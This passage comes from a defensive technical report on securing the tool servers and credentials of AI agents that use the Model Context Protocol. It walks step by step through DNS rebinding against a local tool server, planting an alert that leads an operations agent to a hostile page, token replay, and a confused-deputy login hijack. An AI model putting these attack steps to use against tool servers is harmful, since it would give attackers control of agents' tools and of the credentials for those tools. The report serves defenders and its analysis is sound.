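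This comparison leaves out the IP address because a large site may use many addresses and change them often, and a content delivery network may serve thousands of unrelated sites from one address. Comparing addresses would treat parts of the same site as different sites and unrelated sites as the same one. But comparing names makes the policy depend on DNS records, which the domain's owner controls.

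### From an open tab to a tool call

The attack on the engineer's laptop goes as follows.

1. The engineer follows a link to `http://graphs.attacker.example:3000/`. The attacker's name server returns a public address, with a time-to-live of a second or so, and the browser loads a page from the attacker's web server. The page uses port 3000 because the port is part of the origin and has to match the tool server's.
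2. The attacker changes the DNS record to 127.0.0.1.
3. A script on the page requests `http://graphs.attacker.example:3000/mcp`. The stored DNS answer has expired, so the browser looks up the name again and connects to the tool server on the laptop.
4. The scheme, name and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the tool server as part of the attacker's site. It lets the script set almost any header and read every reply.
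5. The script asks the server for its list of tools, then calls `restart_server`.

The page never receives the cloud credential and doesn't need it, because the tool server attaches the credential to its own requests to the cloud provider. The attack doesn't involve the model. It only requires the engineer to keep the page open long enough, and the attacker can try several common ports to find the tool server. Fox-IT's *State of DNS rebinding in 2023* describes a tool that automates the attack and includes a port scanner that runs inside the page.

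The operations agent could also visit the malicious page. If it opens links in a browser on the machine where its tool servers run, an attacker only needs to plant an alert that links to the page.

### An attack from 1996

Researchers described the first version of DNS rebinding in 1996, according to Jackson and colleagues. A malicious site's DNS answer listed both its own address and the target's, and Java programs in the page could connect to either. The version with a changing DNS record followed in 2001.

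Browsers responded by pinning, or keeping the first address for a name for a fixed time, whatever the time-to-live. In 2007, Jackson and colleagues showed that pinning was no longer enough. Internet Explorer 7 kept an address for 30 minutes, but switched to another within a second if the first stopped responding. Plug-ins such as Java kept their own records of addresses, so an attacker could give the browser one address and the plug-in another. Nearly 90% of the browsers they measured were vulnerable to attacks that took a few hundred milliseconds. They estimated that an attacker could hijack 100,000 internet addresses by spending less than $100 on advertisements that contained the attack.

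Those plug-ins have since disappeared from browsers, but browser caching is still a weak defence. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* notes that behaviour varies so much between browsers and operating systems that people often dismiss the attack as unreliable. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, doesn't help, because the attacker can sign the records of their own domain.

Jackson and colleagues recommended that companies run DNS resolvers that don't return internal addresses for outside names. This can stop step 3, provided the resolver also blocks loopback addresses and the laptop uses that resolver. They also recommended that each server check the Host header.

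### A genuine request and a rebound one

When the agent's client calls the tool, it sends these headers, followed by a body that names the server to restart:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:3000
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: restart_server
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json
```

The hostile page can send the same body with these:

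```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: graphs.attacker.example:3000
Origin: http://graphs.attacker.example:3000
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: restart_server
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json
```

Both connections come from the laptop and arrive at 127.0.0.1. Making the server listen only on that address keeps out other machines on the network but not the browser. The Host and Origin headers help distinguish the two connections, because the browser sets these headers and a script can't change them.

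The Host header contains the name from the URL. The server compares it with a list, usually `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1`, and rejects requests with any other name. To send an accepted name, the page would have to request `http://127.0.0.1:3000` directly. That is a different origin from the page's own, so the browser would no longer let the script read the reply.

**The Origin header** identifies the site whose script made the request. *Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires MCP servers that use HTTP to validate the header on every connection and return a 403 error if it is present and invalid. A missing header is acceptable because ordinary MCP clients, such as Claude Code and Cursor, don't send one.

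Developers can easily get the Origin check wrong. If the server only tests whether Origin and Host agree, the rebound request passes, since both contain the attacker's domain name. Checking for a partial match is also unsafe. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026) describes driver software from ASUS that accepted any origin containing `driverhub.asus.com`. An attacker could pass that check by putting the text at the start of a hostname under their own domain.

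A Host check is enough to stop rebinding, but it doesn't stop a simpler attack, which Corgea's *dynoxide* describes in a program that gives agents access to database tables. A page can send a request straight to the loopback address in `no-cors` mode. The page's script can't read the reply, but an attacker doesn't need the reply to delete a table. The Host header is correct, and only the Origin header shows where the request came from.

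Servers that strictly enforce the July 2026 MCP rules should reject such a request anyway, because a page can't add headers such as `Mcp-Method` in this mode. But the rules let servers that support older clients accept requests without a version header, so checking both Host and Origin is safer.

### Tokens, pipes and sockets

Host and Origin checks work because browsers fill in those headers accurately, but other programs on the laptop can set them to any value. To keep those programs out, the server has to require a token or use a channel that they can't open.

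Requiring a token also stops the web page, because the attacker's script doesn't have it and, as GitHub explains, the browser won't supply a login stored for `127.0.0.1` to a site called `graphs.attacker.example`. But the server must not expose the token. If its web interface includes the token in the first page, a rebound script can read it there. The server must also validate the token properly.

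The Model Context Protocol also recommends two channels that avoid network ports, and web pages can't connect to either. With stdio, the client starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The drawback is that each client normally starts its own copy of the server on its own machine. A Unix domain socket is a local connection point with a place in the file system, so file permissions control who can use it, and several clients can share one server.

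| Defence | Rebound page | Direct request from a page | Another machine | Another program on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to 127.0.0.1 | No | No | Stops it | No |
| Host check | Stops it | No | No | No |
| Origin check | Stops it | Stops it | No | No |
| Token | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Unless the program can read the token |
| stdio | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops ordinary connections |
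| Restricted Unix socket | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Only if it runs as a different user |

For the engineer's laptop, stdio is the best choice unless several clients must share the server. If they do, requiring a token and checking both headers adds little work.

### Permission prompts in browsers

Browser makers have started to restrict these requests. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft standard, sorts addresses into public, local and loopback. The browser must ask the user before a public page can contact a local or loopback address. It checks the address it actually connected to, and repeats the check for every new connection, so changing a DNS record doesn't bypass the check.

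The draft lets only pages loaded over HTTPS ask for permission. The page in the example had to use plain HTTP to match the tool server, so the browser should block its request without a prompt. HTTPS pages that contact their own origin are exempt, because certificate checks already stop rebinding there.

Chrome introduced its local network access prompt in version 142, according to the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* says that version 145 split the permission into one for programs on the user's computer and one for other devices on the network. In April 2026, version 147 extended the prompt to WebSockets, which are long-lived two-way connections, according to QZ's warning to users of its local application.

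Firefox followed in version 153, which turned the protection on by default for desktop users, according to CyberInsider. MDN's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers* gives the release date as 21 July 2026. Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* reports that version 154 covered WebSockets. Safari's engine, WebKit, still had no native prompt on the day Firefox 153 came out, according to Gower (2026) in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*.

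van Ieperen concludes that the prompts are effective against traditional rebinding, but several gaps remain:

- **New windows.** Chrome doesn't restrict navigation of a main window, as Chromium's *Intent to Ship* confirms. van Ieperen cites a bug report of a rebinding attack that exploits this by opening a new window, but didn't test it. The attack probably works because a window loaded from a local address counts as local, and the page that opened it can control it. The user may notice the extra window.
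- **Company proxies.** If Chrome loads a public page through a proxy with a local address, it treats the page as local, and the page can contact other local addresses. An agent's browser behind an egress proxy could lose the protection this way.
- **Pages on the local network.** Chrome's restrictions apply to public pages. The WICG draft gives the example of a captive portal, the sign-in page of a public Wi-Fi network, which could redirect a user to a page that attacks programs on their laptop.
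- **Habit.** In a crawl of 45,000 popular websites, van Ieperen found many requests to local devices, mostly from bot detection, developers' mistakes and attempts to reach installed applications. Frequent unexplained prompts could lead to approval fatigue here too.

According to the draft, browser checks don't excuse vendors from securing their own local services. A server's developer also can't know which browser the user has, so the server has to make its own checks.

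### The same flaw in five development kits

Most developers get MCP's networking code from an official software development kit (SDK) for their programming language. Between December 2025 and May 2026, advisories reported that the TypeScript, Python, Go and Rust SDKs had left local HTTP servers open to DNS rebinding by default. The Java SDK had the same weakness. Each flaw affected every version before the fix.

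| Kit | Flaw | Fixed in | What the new version protects by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | 1.24.0 | Servers on localhost made with `createMcpExpressApp()` |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | 1.23.0 | `FastMCP()` servers whose host is `127.0.0.1` or `localhost` |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | 1.4.0 | HTTP requests that arrive through a loopback address |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | 1.0.0 | Unclear |
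| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | 1.4.0 | All servers that use the kit's HTTP transport |

According to OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), the TypeScript flaw affected only servers that ran on localhost over HTTP, without authentication and without the kit's optional rebinding protection. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) and *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) describe nearly the same conditions for Python and Go. Servers that used stdio were not affected.

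The possible damage depends on the tools. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026), the Rust advisory, notes that MCP servers often run with the user's full privileges and offer access to files or a shell, so a web page might be able to run arbitrary code. van Ieperen describes two programs in which rebinding did allow this: MCP Inspector, a tool for debugging MCP connections, and Transmission, a file-sharing program in which Tavis Ormandy found the flaw in 2017. The advisories for the five kits describe what an attacker could do, but none reports a real attack.

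### Why the protection was off

The TypeScript kit already contained a working Host check, but its developers had left it off so that existing servers would keep working. A kit's developers can't know which names people use to reach a particular server, and accepting only `localhost` would break every server that clients reach at a name such as `tools.example.com`. But a server on localhost has only a few legitimate names, so the kit can safely turn the check on there, as most of the repairs do.

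The Go fix began with *feat* (pcarleton, 2026), a proposed code change meant to make it difficult to run an unprotected local server by mistake. The new code checks the address on which each request arrived instead of relying on the developer's settings. If a request arrived on a loopback address, its Host header must also name the local machine. Existing servers get this check without any change to their code.

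This check breaks a common setup. A reverse proxy receives outside requests and passes them to a server behind it. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the server and keeps the original Host header, the Go kit now rejects its requests. The operator can either turn the check off or have the proxy rewrite the header. Turning the check off is reasonable only if the proxy checks host names itself and nothing else can reach the server directly.

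Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* reports that version 0.25.0 of another MCP server added a list of allowed hosts alongside its list of allowed origins. To preserve compatibility, both lists accept everything by default, and the server prints a warning when it starts. The warning seems too weak a safeguard, because people often let an agent's client start their servers and may never see the output.

MCP's specification requires servers to validate the Origin header, but this rule had little effect. Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability* notes that the Java kit didn't validate the header at all. A shared test in MCP's conformance suite seems to have had more effect. It sends a server a request with a foreign Host header and checks that the server refuses it. pcarleton wrote the Go change partly to see how hard it would be to pass this test.

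### Servers that stay exposed after an upgrade

Upgrading the kit protects only servers built in the way its developers anticipated. GitLab explains that in TypeScript, anyone who set up their own server with Express, a popular web framework, has to add the kit's `hostHeaderValidation()` function. In Python, developers have to configure the protection themselves if they used the lower-level components or gave `FastMCP()` a host such as `0.0.0.0`, which makes a server listen on every network interface.

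The Go check has a similar gap. If the server listens on all interfaces, an attacker can point the hostile name at the laptop's ordinary network address, such as 192.168.1.20, instead of 127.0.0.1. The request doesn't arrive through loopback, so the kit doesn't check it. The attacker has to guess the address, but home and office networks tend to use a few predictable ranges.

Rust's default is the strictest because it applies whatever address the server listens on, but the fix checked only the Host header and left Origin for later. For Java, NVD's *CVE-2026-35568 Detail* confirms that version 1.0.0 fixed the flaw, but neither that page nor Corgea's account states whether developers have to turn anything on.

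The MCP Python SDK's old WebSocket transport, which was never part of the MCP specification, accepted connections without checking the Host or Origin header. Browsers don't apply the same-origin policy to WebSocket replies, so any web page could use such a server without DNS rebinding. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026), version 1.28.1 made the checks available but left them off unless the developer supplies settings, so upgrading alone may not protect a server. The SDK's second major version removes the transport.

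Products built with these kits may also get security fixes later than the kits themselves. Versions 0.9.3 to 0.9.12 of dynoxide were vulnerable because of the Rust kit, and users had to wait for version 0.9.13 to get a fix. That release also added the Origin check that the Rust kit's own fix had left out. Someone who installs a ready-made MCP server may not know which kit it contains.

A direct test is therefore more reliable than a version number. The engineer can send the genuine request above with `curl`, a command-line program that can set any header, and change only the Host to `attacker.example`. A protected server returns a 403 error and runs no tool. The engineer should then restore the Host, add a foreign Origin, and send the request again. If the server listens on more than loopback, the engineer should also repeat both tests through the laptop's network address. The tests should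 call a harmless tool, since an unprotected server will run it.

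## How is a credential confined to one service?

Even if only its rightful client can call a tool server, the server has to send a credential to the service behind it, and that service can copy the credential. Suppose the company issues the operations agent one bearer token that both the ticket tracker and the cloud API accept. Every time the agent opens a ticket, it sends the tracker a token that can also be used to restart servers. An attacker who takes over the tracker can read the token from an incoming request and present it to the cloud API, an attack known as token replay.

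Allowlists and address checks don't stop this attack, because the agent sent its token to an approved name at the correct address, and the attacker calls the cloud API from a machine outside the company's network. Only the cloud API can refuse the token, and to do so it needs a way to tell that the company issued the token for the tracker.

### Four limits on a token

When engineers call a token "restricted", they may mean any of four limits.

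| Limit | What it restricts | Attack that it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Where the token works | A compromised tracker replays the token at the cloud API |
| Scope | What the holder can do there | A thief uses a token for opening tickets to delete the project |
| Lifetime | How long the token works | Someone finds last month's token in a log |
| Key binding | Who can use the token | A thief presents a copied token without the private key that goes with it |

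Limiting a token's lifetime or scope doesn't by itself confine it to one service. If the shared token expires after five minutes, a compromised tracker can still use it at the cloud API until then, and a script can do so in less than a second. If the token's scope is `admin` and both services use that scope name, its holder is an administrator at both. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig (2020), in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, point out that common scope values, such as `channels:read`, describe a kind of access but not where it applies.

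### How a service rejects another service's token

OAuth can set all four limits. Suppose the tracker and the cloud API both trust the company's authorization server, which issues its tokens. To confine a token to the tracker, the three parties do the following.

1. The agent's software asks the authorization server for a token and adds a `resource` parameter with the tracker's URL. Campbell and colleagues' standard, also known as RFC 8707, defines this parameter.
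2. The authorization server decides whether the agent may use the tracker. If not, it returns the error `invalid_target`.
3. If so, it puts the tracker's identifier in the token as the audience, and signs the token.
4. The tracker accepts the token only if it finds its own identifier there.

The agent needs a separate token for the cloud API. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are short pieces of signed JSON. The body of the ticket token might be:

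```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "operations-agent",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "scope": "tickets:create",
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796429400
}
```

The cloud token has a different audience and scope:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "operations-agent",
  "aud": "https://cloud.example.net",
  "scope": "servers:restart",
  "iat": 1796428800,
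  "exp": 1796429400
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, `sub` the agent, and `aud` the service the token is meant for. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970. Each token expires ten minutes after it is issued.

An attacker who controls the tracker now presents the ticket token to the cloud API, which makes these checks:

1. **Signature.** The API verifies it with the issuer's public key. The token is genuine, so it passes.
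2. **Issuer.** The API trusts `login.example.com`, so the token passes.
3. **Expiry.** If the attacker acts within ten minutes, the token passes.
4. **Audience.** The API compares `aud` with its own identifier, finds the tracker's, and returns a 401 error.
5. **Scope.** If the audience had matched, the API would check that the scope covers the requested operation, and return a 403 error if it didn't.

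The attacker can't change the audience without invalidating the signature. But a service that skips the audience check in step 4 accepts the ticket token for anything the token's scope permits, and the omission never shows up in ordinary use. The company can test for it by presenting a fresh ticket token to the cloud API. The test token should have a scope that is valid at the cloud API, so that the API doesn't refuse it for its scope rather than its audience.

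Some tokens are random strings with no readable content, so the service has to ask the authorization server about each one it receives. The reply can include the audience.

### When the audience is missing or too broad

RFC 8707 only recommends that authorization servers restrict a token to the requested resource. An authorization server that doesn't support the parameter may ignore it and issue a token that works more widely. The client may not notice, since it often can't interpret the token. In an individual draft, *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, McGuinness and Hanson (2026) propose that the authorization server return the resource alongside the token so that the client can check it.

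A client can also request too much access by asking for a single token that covers both services with both `tickets:create` and `servers:restart`. This asks for both rights at each service. Either service could then use the token at the other, which recreates the original fault. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one resource per request.

The identifier also has to be narrow enough to separate one customer of the hosted tracker from another, which `https://api.tracker.example/` doesn't do. Campbell and colleagues recommend including the part of the URL that identifies the customer, as in `https://api.tracker.example/our-company/`.

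The client also has to check that the resource identifier matches the address it is connecting to. Otherwise, a malicious tool server could give the cloud API's URL as its own identifier. The client would then obtain a cloud token with the right audience and send it to the malicious server.

Strict audience checks can also reject legitimate requests. The URLs `https://mcp.example.com` and `https://mcp.example.com/` are both valid identifiers, but a simple text comparison treats them as different. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists audience mismatches among the faults in MCP servers and describes a server that couldn't handle requests because a field in the token didn't match. A developer in a hurry may turn the check off, which lets these requests through but would also let through a replayed token.

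### A new token for the next service

When the agent opens a ticket through MCP, its client calls the ticket server, which then calls the tracker. If the client's token has the ticket server as its audience, the tracker should reject it, so the ticket server needs its own token for the tracker.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to get one (RFC 8693). The ticket server sends the client's token to the authorization server and asks for a replacement that works at the tracker. Without the encoding that makes it hard to read, the request looks like this:

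```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic TICKET-SERVER-CREDENTIALS
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://tickets.example.com
&subject_token=TOKEN-FROM-THE-CLIENT
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
```

In the standard's example, the new token works for 60 seconds. The `Authorization` line lets the authorization server check who is requesting the token. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for tokens to other services.

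The new token can identify only the agent, but then the tracker can't detect that the ticket server made the request. The token can instead identify both, with the agent in the `sub` field and the ticket server in the `act` (actor) field. Identifying both is better for the operations agent, because an investigator can then tell from the tracker's logs which program acted and for whom.

Longer chains of actors are harder to verify. An `act` field can contain earlier actors, but services must not use these earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating such a chain, and proposes some.

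Exchanging a token doesn't cancel the old one, and cancelling the old one later may not cancel its replacement, which is a good reason to give the new token a short lifetime. The exchange requires an authorization server that can issue tokens for the next service. If the tracker belongs to another company with its own authorization server, the ticket server normally has to get a separate token from that server.

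### Tokens tied to a key

An audience check doesn't stop a thief from using a token at the service it was issued for. If someone copies the ticket token from a log and uses it within ten minutes, the tracker will accept it. To prevent this, the authorization server can tie the token to a cryptographic key that only the client holds.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a method that works through HTTP headers (RFC 9449):

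1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. For every request to the tracker, the client signs a new proof. The proof contains the HTTP method, the URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The tracker checks the signature, compares the proof with the request, and confirms that the token belongs to the same key.

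A thief who has only the token fails at step 4. Someone who captures a whole request also has a valid proof, but it works only for that method and URL, and only for a short time. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so within that time an attacker might open a ticket with different text. The tracker can prevent this by storing the identifiers of recent proofs and rejecting repeats.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705) describes an alternative that ties the token to the certificate the client uses to identify itself in the TLS connection. This is awkward behind a proxy that decrypts traffic, because the proxy can't present the client's certificate. A DPoP header can pass through such a proxy unchanged.

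Fett and colleagues argue that key binding is better than audience restriction, even against replay at a different service. They write that audience restriction has proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". Two of them, Campbell and Bradley, also wrote the resource-parameter standard, which gives the criticism some weight. Their argument holds for the compromised tracker, which receives only proofs for its own URLs and can't sign one for the cloud API.

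However, key binding protects only against the use of stolen tokens. If a planted alert hijacks the operations agent, the agent's own software will still sign proofs for its requests, so a single key-bound token for everything would let the agent use all of the token's rights at every service. A task that needs only the tracker would be safer with a token that works only there. Key binding also requires every service to verify proofs, while an audience check is a single comparison. The company should probably start with separate audiences, and add key binding for the cloud API if the provider supports it.

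### What MCP requires

MCP's authorization rules are built around the audience. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the following requirements in the revision of 28 July 2026:

- Clients must send the `resource` parameter, with the MCP server's URL, whether or not the authorization server supports it.
- Clients must not send an MCP server any token that its own authorization server didn't issue.
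- Servers must check that each token was issued for them, and must not accept or pass on any other.
- Clients must put the token in the `Authorization` header of every request, and never in the URL.

Most of these requirements are older than the July revision of MCP. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates the requirement to validate audiences to June 2025. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) instead presents the July revision as turning lessons from "audience confusion and confused-deputy failures" into firm requirements. The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no mandatory authentication.

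The same principle now applies to the credentials that identify a client to an authorization server, which the client may have to register to receive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to store these credentials separately for each authorization server and never use them at another. This should stop a malicious MCP server from directing a client to a false authorization server that collects credentials for the real one.

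Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that accepts every request without a token can still comply with the rules. The core rules rely on short token lifetimes to limit the damage from theft, and the list of standards behind them includes neither kind of key-bound token.

A token's scopes can also grow under these rules. When the operations agent's token lacks a permission, the server returns an error listing the required scopes. The client should then request a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before, to avoid losing access. After some weeks, the agent's token may include every permission it has needed. The company can limit this growth by setting a maximum scope for the agent at the authorization server.

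### Why a server must not forward its client's token

The ban on forwarding tokens prohibits token passthrough, in which the ticket server sends the client's token to the tracker instead of obtaining a second one. This shortcut takes one line of code. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* classifies it as a fault.

Forwarding the token works only if both the ticket server and the tracker accept it, so anyone who steals it from either can use it at the other. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, forwarding also weakens controls and records. A client with the token can call the tracker directly and avoid any request limits or checks in the ticket server. The tracker's logs may attribute the ticket server's requests to someone else. If the ticket server forwards a token without validating it, the tracker may still treat it as validated.

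Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a separate token for the upstream service, issued by that service's authorization server. This applies even to a ticket server that has no rules of its own for clients to bypass, because it may need rules later, and they are easier to add if the tokens are already separate.

### Confused deputies

Separate tokens don't help if a server uses the right token for the wrong person, which is an example of the confused deputy problem. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory to record usage statistics, and it let users choose a file for its debugging output. When a user chose the system's billing file, which the user had no permission to overwrite, the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the billing records.

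MCP has a version of this problem that involves logins. Suppose the ticket server connects to the hosted tracker under one fixed client ID for all its users, and also lets new MCP clients register themselves. An attacker can then proceed as follows.

1. An engineer connects a genuine client through the ticket server. The tracker's login page asks for consent and sets a cookie in the engineer's browser, recording that the engineer has approved the ticket server.
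2. The attacker registers a new client with the ticket server and gives their own web address as the place to send the result of a login.
3. The attacker sends the engineer a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. The engineer clicks the link. The tracker finds the cookie and skips the consent page, because it knows only the ticket server and the engineer has already approved that.
5. The ticket server sends an authorization code, which the client can trade for a token, to the attacker's address.
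6. The attacker trades the code for a token and uses the tracker as the engineer.

The attacker's token has the correct audience, so an audience check doesn't detect the attack. Instead, MCP requires the ticket server to ask the user for consent itself, separately for each client, before sending them to the tracker. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the result. The server must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one.

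MCP now discourages the open registration in step 2, but many servers still offer it. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that did, and 114 let an anonymous client register any return address. At 72, the consent page didn't show where the result would go.

Some servers are confused deputies even when the login involved no trick. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP servers that obtain authorization once, store it, and then use it for every caller. If the ticket server works this way, any other program that can reach it can open tickets with the engineer's authority, without stealing a credential. To prevent this, the server has to identify the caller on every request and use only that caller's authorization.

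### Services that offer only a fixed key

Many services give programs a static API key instead of an OAuth token. The key is a fixed secret that works until someone cancels it. It is usually confined to one provider because other providers don't accept it. But a single key may give access to every service a cloud provider offers, and anyone with a copy can use it.

The company can still approximate the other limits. It should create a separate key for each agent at each service. If the operations agent shares a key with a reporting script, the company can't tell from the tracker's logs which of them deleted a ticket, and cancelling the key stops both. Each key should have only the rights its agent needs. If the tracker offers only keys with a user's full rights, the company can create a user with few rights and issue the key to that user.

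Regularly replacing the key, called rotation, limits how long it works. The company creates a second key, switches the agent to it, checks that nothing still uses the first key, and then cancels that key. If keys are rotated every 30 days, one copied at a random moment works for another 15 days on average. Rotation helps against someone who finds an old key in a backup, but hardly at all against someone who uses a stolen key within minutes.

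Under MCP's rules, servers using stdio should take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means environment variables. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, advises against storing credentials there. It gives the example of a tool that prints every environment variable, including the keys for a model provider, a cloud account and a database. It recommends a secret manager, a separate service that stores credentials and controls who can read them.

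The two pieces of advice are compatible if the secret manager gives each server process only its own key at startup. A tool that prints the ticket server's environment would then reveal the tracker's key but not the cloud provider's. A credential broker avoids this exposure too by keeping the key away from the agent and its tools.

Keys also leak through ordinary mistakes. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports 1,748 valid keys for 14 popular services exposed on public websites. Most exposures appeared only in the finished sites, so a scan of source code would have missed them. The figure isn't specific to agents, but an agent's key can leak the same way if a developer builds it into a web page.

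### How MCP servers handle credentials in practice

Zhou and colleagues conducted the largest recent measurement of live servers, finding 7,973 remote MCP servers through search engines for internet-connected devices. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, actively tested a smaller group in July 2026. Huang and colleagues analysed MCP server code and did some live testing.

| Study | Sample | Finding |
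|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Zhou and colleagues | 119 OAuth servers with open registration | All had at least one of nine flaws |
| Padilla | 414 internet-facing servers | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers | 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorization |

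The 91.8% of servers that Padilla found without OAuth may not all have been open to anyone, because some may still have required a static key. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The difference may come from how the researchers found and selected their servers. Padilla tested only 414 of the 640 confirmed servers, and servers that allow access without credentials are easier to test.

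Many of these servers are probably experiments. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later. In a random sample of the open servers, Zhou and colleagues found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which anyone could query for more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also limited their 119 OAuth servers to ones with open registration, because they could test those without asking each operator for access. Most of the 325 flaws they confirmed concerned registration, consent or the protection of authorization codes. Their results provide little evidence about servers that approve each client by hand.

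Huang and colleagues' 46.4% figure probably overstates the immediate danger, since reusing one authorization does little harm when only one user's client can reach the server. They also examined 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP and found that 8 (about 9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely, which is still a high rate for widely used software.

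Credentials also leak from the servers' own code. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) applied automated code analysis to 10,655 MCP servers and found leaks of private data in every programming language it covered. Its case studies include exposed bearer tokens, API keys and unencrypted login details.

None of these figures measures how many servers check the audience. Zhou and colleagues' nine flaws don't include a missing audience check, and Padilla's figure covers only whether a server uses OAuth. WorkOS (2026) writes that developers still widely omit both the `resource` parameter and the audience check. That is plausible, given how many servers lack authentication altogether, but WorkOS sells login software and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

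### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, criminals made large-scale use of OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent. Companies put Drift on their websites and connect it to other systems, especially Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. According to the law firm MWE's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers had access to the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025. They stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts.

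Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used these tokens to copy data from Salesforce. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, The Hacker News (2025) reported. On 9 August, the attackers also opened a few Google Workspace mailboxes with tokens from Drift's email feature, according to Wiz, a cloud security company. Salesforce answered the attackers' requests because they carried valid tokens. Krebs on Security (2025), citing Google's findings, reported that the thefts from Salesforce didn't involve any flaw in its platform.

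Audience restriction would not have prevented this, because the thieves used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce and Google tokens at Google. They could reach several services because Drift held a token for each, and one intrusion exposed them all. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google advised customers to treat the tokens for Drift's other integrations as compromised too. Separate tokens normally let a customer cancel one connection and keep the rest, but they lose much of that advantage when the same company stores them all.

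A narrower **scope** would have reduced the losses. The thieves copied support cases, accounts, user records and sales opportunities, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). A website's chat agent needs to record new enquiries and perhaps look up existing customers, but it seems unlikely that every installation also needed to export support cases in bulk.

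A shorter **lifetime** might have helped, but only if it covered refresh tokens, which the thieves had also stolen. A client uses these longer-lived credentials to get new access tokens without asking the user again. If the thieves took the tokens by the end of June, some still worked at least 39 days later. Authorization servers can replace a refresh token each time the client uses it and reject the old one. A copy from June would then have stopped working the next time Drift refreshed its connection, although thieves who still had access could have copied the replacement.

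**Key binding** would probably have helped most if Drift had kept its private keys where the attackers couldn't copy them, such as in hardware that signs proofs without releasing the key. The stolen tokens would then have been useless on the attackers' own machines. If Drift had stored the keys beside the tokens, the attackers could have taken both.

The thieves also looked for a way into other services. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes how they exported large amounts of Salesforce data and then searched it. ThaiCERT reports that they wanted AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People paste such secrets into support cases. The operations agent could do the same by copying log lines into a ticket, so the company should remove anything that looks like a key before the agent's software sends the ticket. Otherwise, a thief who can only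 read tickets may find a working cloud API key in one.

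## Can an agent use a credential it never holds?

A key that works only at the tracker can still leak from the agent's own environment. The agent's software normally needs the key to send a request, so a hijacked agent or a malicious package can read it too. Many operators also store keys where they are easy to read. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes an agent deployment in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, in workspace files, and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software in general still handles secrets ad hoc.

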